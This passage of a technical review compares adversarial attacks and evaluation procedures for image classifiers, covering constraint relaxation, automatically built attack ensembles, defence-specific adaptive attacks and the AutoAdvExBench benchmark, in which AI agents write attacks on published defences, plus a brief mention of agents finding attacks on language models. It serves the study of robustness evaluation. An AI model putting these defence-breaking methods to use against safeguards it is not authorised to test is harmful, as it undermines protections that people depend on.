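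Running AutoAttack on the million pictures would have taken months, so Xie and colleagues ran it on a random 10,000. AutoAttack's estimates were 0.1 to 0.8 points below PMA's. Nearly all the figures in this comparison, for every attack, are multiples of 0.02 points, as they would be with a sample of 5,000 pictures, so the published table may cover much less than the full set.

### The Constraint Relaxation Attack

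The attack by Pan and colleagues lets the search leave the allowed set for a while. A point slightly outside the radius may lie on a path to an adversarial example inside it, and a search that never goes outside can't follow that path. The Constraint Relaxation Attack works as follows:

1. Run PGD once, and rank the wrong classes by their probability on the perturbed image.
2. Take the highest-ranked wrong class as the target and return to the original image. The number of targets is the logarithm of the number of classes.
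3. Move each pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the target class relative to the true class. Start with α at half the radius and halve it every 30 iterations.
4. In the first ten of every 30 iterations, allow perturbations up to ε + α. At iteration 20, pull the perturbation back to ε − α. In all other iterations, use the normal limit ε.
5. After each step, clip a copy of the image to the true radius ε and test it. Stop if the model misclassifies the copy.

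With a radius of 8 pixel levels, α starts at 4. The limit is 12 for ten iterations, 8 for the next ten, 4 for one, and 8 for the last nine. In the next 30 iterations α is 2, so the limits are 10, 8, 6 and 8. Since only clipped copies can count as successes, the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The attack runs up to five times. Each run after the first includes only images on which the true class's score led by less than 0.05 in the previous run. Pan and colleagues describe this as a margin loss below 0.05. The loss must be the true-class score minus the wrong-class score, because the opposite difference is negative for every unbroken image. The rule serves the same purpose as discarding in Adaptive Auto Attack, but it uses a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. If the scores are logits, multiplying them all by a constant would change which images get another run.

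Pan and colleagues tested the attack on 105 RobustBench models under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Models with more successes than AutoAttack | Forward passes, times fewer | Backward passes, times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 60 | 46.0 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 of 30 | 27.1 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | 13 of 15 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| All | 95 of 105 | 38.3 | 15.9 |

The reported pass counts are lower than the published settings allow. The attack runs for up to 150 iterations per target, with one backward pass per iteration. On the network by Cui and colleagues, 67.55% of the images survive and must go through all 150 iterations, so the average should be at least 101 backward passes per test image, but the reported figure is 62. Either the runs were shorter than described or the count left out some passes. With two targets at full length, the attack would need a little over 200 backward passes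 per image, still about a sixth as many as AutoAttack.

The attack's speed seems to come mostly from choosing targets, stopping on success and dropping images, rather than from relaxing the radius. Without relaxation, the three top CIFAR-10 models still classified 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61% of images correctly under the attack, almost the same as under AutoAttack (73.71%, 72.08% and 71.59%). Relaxation lowered these figures by 0.1 to 0.3 points, to 73.59%, 71.85% and 71.42%. Adding it to the Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two networks.

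On the network by Cui and colleagues, the new attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. A gain this small could be luck, so Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds. It never broke ten of them, and it broke each of the other eight in between 5% and 47% of the runs. The average success rate over all 18 was 12.56%, so a typical rerun would break about two.

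The ten repeated failures are good evidence of a real difference, since an image that AutoAttack breaks in 3% of runs would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of surviving 100 runs. The average is less informative because Pan and colleagues chose images that AutoAttack had already failed on, which favours a low success rate. They also didn't report rerunning their own attack on these images, so its 18 successes may include some lucky ones too.

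### Adding more attacks

A second attack is useful if it breaks images that the first one misses. Xie and colleagues paired PMA with each of 16 other attacks and got the best results from targeted Auto-PGD. This pair beat AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in 25% of AutoAttack's time. PMA alone takes 3%, so the second attack takes about seven times as long as the first. On the CIFAR-10 models, adding targeted Auto-PGD lowered the robustness estimate by 0.05 to 0.52 points.

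They then ran all 17 attacks in sequence. Pan and colleagues also tested ten of the CIFAR-10 networks, so the two sets of results can be shown side by side. The table names each network after its first developer and gives estimated robust accuracy in percent.

| Network | AutoAttack | PMA | PMA and targeted Auto-PGD | All 17 attacks | Constraint Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.05 | 71.00 | 70.99 |
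| Wang, 70 layers | 70.70 | 70.67 | 70.61 | 70.56 | 70.56 |
| Bai | 68.06 | 68.43 | 67.91 | 67.07 | 67.35 |
| Cui | 67.75 | 67.72 | 67.63 | 67.57 | 67.55 |
| Wang, 28 layers | 67.31 | 67.33 | 67.20 | 67.20 | 67.21 |
| Rebuffi, 70 layers | 66.59 | 66.80 | 66.57 | 66.52 | 66.51 |
| Gowal, 2021 | 66.14 | 66.24 | 66.09 | 66.04 | 66.08 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 65.89 | 65.95 | 65.86 | 65.82 | 65.74 |
| Huang | 65.78 | 65.87 | 65.72 | 65.68 | 65.71 |
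| Rebuffi, 106 layers | 64.68 | 64.69 | 64.60 | 64.52 | 64.47 |

The Constraint Relaxation Attack gives a lower robustness estimate than the 17 attacks combined on five networks, the same estimate on one network, and a higher estimate on four. The networks are very probably the same in both papers, because their AutoAttack figures differ by at most 0.04 points. At 100 iterations per run, the 17 attacks take about 4,100 iterations on an image that none of them breaks, many times more than the Constraint Relaxation Attack takes.

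Most of those iterations don't break any images. On the network by Peng and colleagues, for example, the last ten attacks in the sequence broke none. The 16 attacks after PMA are mostly variations on PGD with different losses and step sizes, so they tend to fail on the same images.

The exception is the Bai network, which combines the outputs of two classifiers. The 17 attacks together gave an estimate for it 0.99 points below AutoAttack's and 0.28 points below the Constraint Relaxation Attack's. Using several attacks helps more on an unusual model, because an evaluator can't tell in advance which one will work. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, one good attack finds almost everything the other tested attacks can find.

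### Building an ensemble automatically

Choosing complementary attacks by hand takes experience. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with a method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble and tries every available attack at every allowed length. It then adds the one that breaks the most new images per iteration, and repeats. Writing Q(A) for the share of images that ensemble A breaks, each round picks the attack a and length t that maximise

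$$\frac{Q(A \text{ with } a \text{ run for } t \text{ iterations}) - Q(A)}{t}$$

AutoAE stops when no attack breaks anything new or when its next choice would exceed the compute budget.

Suppose there are three attacks, each with one fixed length, and 100 correctly classified images.

| Attack | Iterations | Images broken | Broken per iteration | New images after A | New per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
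| A | 50 | 1 to 20 | 0.40 | | |
| B | 100 | 1 to 35 | 0.35 | 15 | 0.15 |
| C | 100 | 17 to 40 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.20 |

AutoAE picks A first. B is stronger than C on its own, but it breaks only images that A already breaks, so AutoAE picks C next. Together, A and C break 40 images in 150 iterations. The search then ends because adding B would break no more images.

The method has a guarantee because the gains diminish: an attack can never break more new images when added to a larger ensemble than when added to a smaller one. Let T be the number of iterations AutoAE ends up using, and let Δ be the difference between its current success rate and the best possible one for T iterations. The best ensemble could close the whole gap in T iterations, so at least one attack in it must close at least Δ/T per iteration. AutoAE picks the attack with the highest rate, so adding t iterations leaves at most

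$$\Delta\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

After T iterations, at most 1/e of the original gap remains, so AutoAE achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate.

This guarantee applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble, with fixed random seeds and with each attack running separately from the original image. It also compares AutoAE only with ensembles that use the same number of iterations. In the example, with a compute budget of 100, AutoAE would pick A and then stop because C no longer fits, having broken 20 images in 50 iterations. That is only 57% of the 35 images that B alone would have broken within the budget.

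The factor of 63% is also loose for this purpose. If the best ensemble breaks 40% of the correctly classified images, the guarantee is only 25.3%, whereas serious attacks on the same model usually differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

Liu, Peng and Tang also state a second guarantee, that AutoAE's expected number of iterations is at most four times the smallest possible. They define this number as the share of images still unbroken, summed over an endless run. If even one image can never be broken, the sum is infinite for every ensemble, so the guarantee is meaningless unless the evaluator excludes such images.

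At the end, if the ensemble contains runs of the same attack with different lengths, AutoAE keeps only the longest. This can lose some successful attacks, because a longer run of Auto-PGD doesn't always succeed on every input that a shorter run did.

The method worked well on models it had not learned from. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each with at most 1,000 iterations. To build them, they used 5,000 training images and two CIFAR-10 networks that ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 stronger defences. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.46 points below AutoAttack's. Under ℓ2, 11 of the 15 estimates were identical to AutoAttack's. In 29 of the 45 cases, the result was lower than the best figure then on RobustBench.

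Liu, Peng and Tang built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model of the time, the 70-layer network by Rebuffi and colleagues, but its robust accuracy estimate of 46.3% is hard to believe. On the same network, their general ensemble gave 66.53%, the 17 attacks gave 66.52%, and the Constraint Relaxation Attack gave 66.51%. The special ensemble contained four well-known kinds of attack, so it is unlikely to have found some 2,000 adversarial examples that all the others missed. A bug that let perturbations exceed the radius could explain the result.

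They also list weaknesses of the method itself. The attacks available to AutoAE may be too similar to complement each other, or the model used for construction may be so weak that every attack breaks it equally well. Because AutoAE only adds attacks, it also can't replace an early choice that later becomes redundant.

### Robustness curves over the perturbation radius

AutoAE builds an ensemble for one radius. Measuring robustness at every radius requires attacks like FAB, which look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. One set of these perturbation sizes gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, because an image counts as robust at every radius below its perturbation size.

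Two models' robust accuracy curves can cross when minimal adversarial distances vary more on one model than on the other. Suppose every image has a distance of 1 on model P, while on model Q half the images have a distance of 0.5 and the other half 2. At a radius of 0.75, P is 100% robust and Q is 50% robust. At 1.5, P is 0% robust and Q is still 50% robust. Robust accuracy at radius zero is clean accuracy, so the ranking must also change at small radii if the most accurate model on clean images isn't the most robust one.

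Scionis and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks swapped ranks when the ℓ2 radius grew beyond the usual 0.5. At 0.5, the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks correctly classified 71.1% of images under AutoAttack, while the one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together classified 58.9% correctly. Reversals beyond the usual radius were rarer under ℓ∞, where they found only one, on ImageNet. Across the whole range of radii, however, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

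They also rank models by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a radius but still requires choosing a norm. A network by Gowal and colleagues ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but between 13th and 16th under the other three norms. The area also weights all radii equally, including those large enough that a perturbation might change what the picture shows. Someone who cares about a particular radius still needs the curve's value there.

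### The attack frontier

An evaluator needs a baseline to compare attacks over a whole curve. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran a large pool of attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the curve drawn from the sizes of these perturbations the attack frontier. It is the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce.

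The Attack Optimality Index measures how close attack a comes to the frontier a\*. Let ρ(0) be the clean accuracy, ε₀ the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and U the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - U_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - U_{a^*}}$$

Suppose the model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest distances in the pool are 1, 2 and 4. Attack a finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 4.5. The area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above ε₀ = 4 counted as 4. The frontier's area is therefore 7/3, the attack's is 7.5/3, and the index is (4 − 7.5/3) / (4 − 7/3), or 0.9. The attack's larger distance on the second image lowers its index, but its larger distance on the third does not, because both 4 and 4.5 count as 4.

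AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limits each implementation to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. Under ℓ∞, the best average scores were 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, both for targeted Auto-PGD.

Different versions of the same attack often differed more than different attacks did. Cinà and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the ART library. The ART version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes early. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original version scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97%. The main difference they found was the default loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. An evaluator with little compute should therefore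 check a library's default settings before adding another attack.

### Ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries

Scionis and colleagues used the index to build ensembles from minimum-distance attacks. Their procedure resembles AutoAE's, except that each round picks the change with the largest increase in the average index per added query. A query is one forward or backward pass. They describe the procedure as a heuristic and prove no bound. The procedure can give each run between 100 and 1,000 queries and can add restarts and runs aimed at particular classes.

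They built the ensembles on 17 models and saved them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble contains the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and move to a larger one later without repeating work. Under ℓ∞, the procedure divided the queries as follows, with restarts and targeted runs counted toward the attack they belong to.

| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
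|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Minimum-distance Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| Minimum-distance Auto-PGD, DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

The last two are new versions of Auto-PGD that shrink the radius after each success and expand it otherwise. The smallest ensemble uses 60% of its queries on the DLR version, mostly for restarts. Another attack, Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent, is worth adding only in the largest ensemble.

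Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 models they had not used to build them, using 1,000 images per model. The table shows the number of models on which each ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the standard radius.

| Norm and measure | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1, standard radius | 2 | 7 | 10 |
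| ℓ2, whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2, standard radius | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞, whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞, standard radius | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ensembles do best under ℓ2, where the largest one lowered the estimate at the standard radius by an average of 1.5 points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's estimate at the standard radius was on average 0.2 points lower than the largest ensemble's, and AutoAttack never needed more than 6,691 queries per image on these models. AutoAttack is therefore the better use of compute for a single ℓ∞ estimate at that radius. One run of the ensemble is enough to produce the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack would have to be run again at every radius.

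Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 helped most under ℓ1, where the average index rose from 97.83% to 98.94%. Under ℓ∞, it rose only from 99.29% to 99.57%. The average index on the 13 new models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17 models used to build the ensembles, so the procedure had not just fitted the ensembles to those 17.

The whole-curve comparison may slightly understate AutoAttack's strength. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below those lines, interpolation overstates the area and makes AutoAttack look weaker. Several of the differences under ℓ∞ are 0.1 points or less, small enough for this error to matter.

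### The best attack in the pool and the true distance

An index of 100% means that no attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation, though one may exist. If an image's minimal adversarial distance is 1 and every attack in the pool stops at 3, they all get a perfect score for that image. Adding a stronger attack to the pool would lower the other attacks' scores, even though they would still find the same perturbations.

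The frontier is an upper bound on the true curve, like every other attack result, and the index can't measure the gap between the two. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool limits the quality of their frontiers. They publish a fixed pool as a common reference, which makes scores comparable but not more accurate.

The same problem affects a shortcut they recommend for comparing a new defence with an established one. The evaluator attacks the new model with 4,000 queries and rejects it if its curve is already below the established model's curve from 12,000 queries. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so it would stay below that one. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness. If that model only appears robust because of gradient masking, a different attack could push its curve below the new model's, in which case the evaluator would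 have rejected the better defence.

A pool of attacks is most misleading when a defence masks gradients. All the attacks that Scionis and colleagues use need gradients, so such a defence can make the whole pool fail. The frontier then lies far above the true curve, yet an attack can still score close to 100% because the others have failed too. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients, which would help against some defences, but a fixed pool can still miss a weakness that depends on how one defence works.

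## When the attack must be adapted to the defence

Researchers call an attack "adaptive" in two senses. It may be a fixed program that adjusts itself to the model under test, or it may be an attack that someone has changed after studying how a particular defence works. Every attack described so far has been a fixed program. A defence can withstand the first kind of adaptive attack and fail completely against the second.

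### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An automatically adaptive attack adjusts its starting points or effort to the model's responses. The Adaptive Auto Attack by Liu and colleagues, for example, learns its starting directions and selects which images to drop. But it uses the same loss and update rule on every model, and it always follows the model's gradients. A defence-specific attack is one that a person or an AI agent has redesigned around one defence's mechanism, perhaps by replacing the loss or attacking a simplified copy of the network.

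A dispute over Sabre, a 2024 defence that filters noise out of each image before classifying it, was about this difference. Sabre's developers wrote that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) objected that they had never designed an attack against Sabre. They replied that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that attacks designed for Sabre were outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answered that the field uses "adaptive" for attacks adapted to the details of a defence, and noted that Croce and Hein themselves had called AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary".

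Sabre also shows why the first kind can't replace the second. Its developers revised the code several times after Carlini's criticism, and one version rounded the filter's input to a few levels. The gradient of a rounded value is zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Better starting directions would not have helped, because an attack needs gradients to find them, and extra iterations would not have changed the image. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the perturbations, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

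In the original version, the filter had useful gradients, but the evaluation code used BPDA, a technique that exposes weaknesses in other defences, to replace them with a crude approximation. Removing the approximation also reduced accuracy to 0%. Whether to replace a gradient therefore depends on the defence.

### Three defences before and after redesign

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences, almost all of which had already faced attacks that their developers considered adaptive. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation on each input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) covers a more recent case. The table shows the robust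 accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from each paper.

| Defence | First reported | Standard attack | Defence-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 34.5% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 72% | 61.8% | 10.9% |

The ℓ∞ radius is 2/255 for closed-loop control and about 8/255 for the others. The results within a row do not always come from the same network. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack figure for k-winners-take-all is for a network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, and the researchers who re-evaluated the other two defences trained their own copies. These differences are small compared with the drops in the last column.

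### Gradients that change at every step

k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive, so the class scores jump. The gradient is accurate between two jumps, but that region is so small that the gradient says almost nothing about where an adversarial example lies. The developers designed the defence to have this effect.

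Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the developers' 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then estimated the average slope of the loss around the current image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies, which smooths out jumps in the loss. After 100 steps using these estimates, the network classified almost none of the images correctly.

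AutoAttack also exposes most of the problem, mainly because Square doesn't use gradients. A fixed ensemble can therefore reveal gradient masking without anyone reading the defence's code, though its estimate here was still about 18 points too high if the two networks are comparable. At 20,000 copies per step, 100 steps of the redesigned attack take two million evaluations per image, over 250 times the most passes AutoAttack used in Scionis and colleagues' ℓ2 tests.

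### Detectors and the choice of loss

Some defences use a detector to reject suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. An attack on such a defence succeeds only if the model misclassifies the input and the detector accepts it, but a standard loss measures only misclassification.

The detector in *The Odds are Odd*, one of the 13 defences, adds random noise to the image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. Suppose it rejects any image whose lead shrinks by more than 3 points. The threshold is invented, but the pattern is the one Tramèr and colleagues describe.

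| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss of lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| PGD example | 20 | 10 | 10 | reject |
| Example just past the class boundary | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | reject |

PGD raises the wrong class's score as far as it can, so the model's confidence is abnormally high, and more iterations make the image easier to detect. Stopping at the first misclassification, as Liu and colleagues' attack does, tends to leave the image near the decision boundary, where noise changes the prediction. Neither approach is designed to give the wrong class a lead of ordinary size that persists when noise is added.

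Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective to finding a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits as an unaltered image of another class. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise, compared with the 71.4% of adversarial examples its developers had reported. When the attack also averaged its objective over the noise, the detector caught none, and the network misclassified every image. The developers had also tried averaging over noise, but with the ordinary loss, and it had achieved little.

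### Defences that optimise at test time

A test-time defence does extra computation on each input before producing a prediction. It may purify the image by trying to remove the perturbation, or it may adjust the network's internal values. Closed-loop control adjusts these values, using several steps of gradient descent to choose corrections to each layer's output.

Its developers argued that computing gradients through this optimisation was too difficult, so they attacked the network without the corrections and tested the perturbed images on the full defence. Croce and colleagues repeated this attack with 20 steps of PGD and measured 34.5% accuracy. They then treated the corrections as constants and followed the gradient of the final forward pass. This gradient is only approximate, but it reduced accuracy to 9.5% with the same 20 steps, and Auto-PGD reduced it further to 5.6%. Most of the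 improvement therefore came from a better gradient rather than more iterations.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness when an evaluator uses it in this indirect way, because it returns the unperturbed image whenever it fails to fool the original network. If that network is robust, most of the images that the evaluator passes to the full defence are clean. For SODEF, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation, accuracy under this procedure was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead passed on the strongest perturbations found, whether or not they had fooled the original network, accuracy was 52.2%. The original network scored 53.9%, so the defence had made it slightly less robust.

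Gradient-free attacks can fail too. The anti-adversary defence alters each image to increase the network's confidence in its current prediction. This leaves the predictions essentially unchanged but flattens the scores that both PGD and Square rely on. The developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% both with and without the defence, using an attack that relies only on the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image.

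All nine defences were less robust than reported, and four made an already robust network weaker. The nine defences also took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image as the network alone, which makes them slow to attack. The slowest purifies each image with 110 forward and 110 backward passes. Croce and colleagues attacked it for 1,000 iterations, or at least 220,000 passes per image, and its accuracy fell from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

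Even a redesigned attack may be too weak, as later work on purification with diffusion models showed. These generative models remove noise in many small steps, so the gradient must pass through a long computation, which uses a lot of memory and can make the gradient vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (Kang and Song, 2023) added losses at intermediate steps and lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20% compared with earlier attacks. *ADBM* (2024) still found the existing adaptive evaluations insufficient. It recommends computing the full gradient, with intermediate values recomputed to save memory, and averaging it over many random draws.

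### Ensemble everything everywhere

This defence makes noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and returns the third-highest score for each class. The defence has no iterative optimisation at test time, and its gradients look meaningful to people. An unrestricted attack towards "cat" produces cat-like features, an effect researchers had previously seen in robust models.

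Zhang and colleagues found two obstacles to standard attacks. The random noise changes the gradient at every evaluation, and CrossMax masks the gradient, probably because each class's score comes from one layer at a time and small changes to the input can change which layer that is. They therefore attacked a copy of the network that averages the layers instead, then tested the perturbed images on the real defence. They also used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with each indented step added to those above it.

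| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;+ copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;+ EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;+ another loss, more steps and draws | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a redesigned Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Attacking the copy without CrossMax made a larger difference than any other step added to PGD on both datasets. The figures come from only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 points at 61.8% and 3 points at 10.9%. These errors are far too small to explain the gap between the two figures. The attack runs for up to 400 steps with 100 random draws per step, so it computes up to 40,000 gradients per image.

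The first version of the evaluation ran several attacks in succession and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the allowed radius. A developer of the defence found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program that runs only the original defence. This check is more important for new attack code than for AutoAttack, because few people have used the new code.

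### The case for a fixed procedure

The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke also show the weakness of relying on redesigning the attack for each defence. Most of their developers had tried to adapt an attack, but none had tried hard enough. A defence-specific estimate depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, and developers have little incentive to break their own work. If an expert spends a month on one defence and an afternoon on another, their scores may differ because of the unequal effort.

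A fixed procedure tests every model the same way and takes no expert time. It is also often stronger than the developers' own attacks, as AutoAttack was in nearly all of Croce and Hein's tests.

The case for a fixed attack is strongest for plain adversarially trained networks, which have no filter, detector or random component for an attacker to remove and usually have informative gradients. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in ways that matter for training but not for evaluation, so an attack that works on one probably works on the others. A fixed attack therefore ranks these networks sensibly, although differences of a few tenths of a point may still depend on the attack.

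The argument fails when a defence adds a component that interferes with the attack's search, because the same attack may then be strong on one model and useless on another. RobustBench's entry rules exclude many such defences. An evaluator who includes them can report the AutoAttack figure for comparison and use the lower figure, from an attack adapted to the defence, as the estimate of robustness.

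### Searching for a defence-specific attack

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their adaptive attacks, only the right combination of known ones. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but a computer can search through combinations, and Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a program to do this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. The program is called Adaptive AutoAttack and is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method, which has almost the same name.

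The program first searches for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers and replacing the gradients of individual operations, and tests each change with Auto-PGD. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each from eight basic methods with different losses and settings. For each place in the sequence, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. Each new attack targets the images that the earlier ones missed.

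On 10 of 24 defences, the program broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack. The table shows six examples, with robust accuracy in percent and running times in minutes. The last column gives robust accuracy under the best hand-designed attack, where Yao and colleagues include one in their comparison.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | AutoAttack time | Search and attack time | By hand |
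|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal) | 62.80 | 62.79 | 818 | 987 | |
| Adversarial training (Carmon) | 59.53 | 59.51 | 638 | 857 | |
| Input transformations (Guo) | 22.30 | 12.14 | 19 | 116 | |
| Detector (Stutz) | 77.64 | 26.87 | 101 | 864 | 31.6 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 5.40 | 2.31 | 95 | 974 | 0.16 |
| Detector (Hu) | 6.25 | 3.07 | 110 | 558 | 0 |

The search gained at most 0.08 points on the five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, which supports using a fixed procedure for them. Its large gains were on defences with detectors, random components or masked gradients. For the Stutz detector, Yao and colleagues extended the sequence to eight attacks and beat the best result by hand. For k-winners-take-all, they deliberately left out the averaging attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used, and the search found a substitute that was nearly as good.

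Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the program can only combine the pieces they give it. They chose those pieces by studying attacks that had broken earlier defences, so the results partly reflect what human experts had already learned. If attacking a defence required a new kind of loss, a person or a capable agent would still have to write it.

### AutoAdvExBench

An AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so it is not limited to a list of attack components. AutoAdvExBench tests how well agents do this. The agent receives the source code of a defence, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a fixed radius. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half of its clean accuracy.

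The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and 24 exercises from a course on evaluating robustness. The exercises are also based on published defences, but their code is short and easy to read. In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

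Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the strongest set of agents together broke 87% and 37% respectively. The project's public page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists runs only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

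Many failures in the March tests had little to do with robustness. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When a defence ran but had misleading gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix them, as human experts do when they attack a specific defence.

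Under this threshold, a defence with 90% clean accuracy counts as broken once an attack reduces its accuracy to 44%, even if its true robust accuracy is zero. An attack can therefore "break" a defence and still greatly overestimate its robustness. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a network that is truly robust on more than half of the images it classifies correctly without an attack can never count as broken.

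For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents found attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones under a fixed compute budget.

### Counting the cost of design

Published running times often cover only the finished attack. In Yao and colleagues' tests on the network by Gowal and colleagues, the attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, a speed-up of 3.6 times. But finding the attack took another 761 minutes, so a single evaluation took longer in total. If the search takes D minutes, the finished attack R and AutoAttack A, the search saves time only after more than

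$$\frac{D}{A-R}$$

evaluations. Here that is 1.3, so the search pays off on the second network, provided that the same attack works equally well on it.

A search with too little compute can also miss a weakness. At a radius of 4/255, a k-winners-take-all network still classified 64.91% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the attack found by the search. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit for each attack to 30 seconds per image, the second figure fell to 17.70%. The search and the attack then took 64 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

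Using an agent adds a charge for the model, which was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests. A full run over all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, or about 20 to 45 minutes per defence. At $0.51 per attempt and a 13% success rate, each real defence broken cost about $4, excluding the work of building the agent.

Human effort is harder to count, and the re-evaluations of the defences in this section don't report the hours spent. An evaluator can at least record the working time, the failed attempts, and the passes used for tuning and for the final attack. Without that record, readers may assume that 40,000 gradients per image was all the work an attack required, even if it also took weeks to design.

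## What an attack-based estimate can and cannot certify

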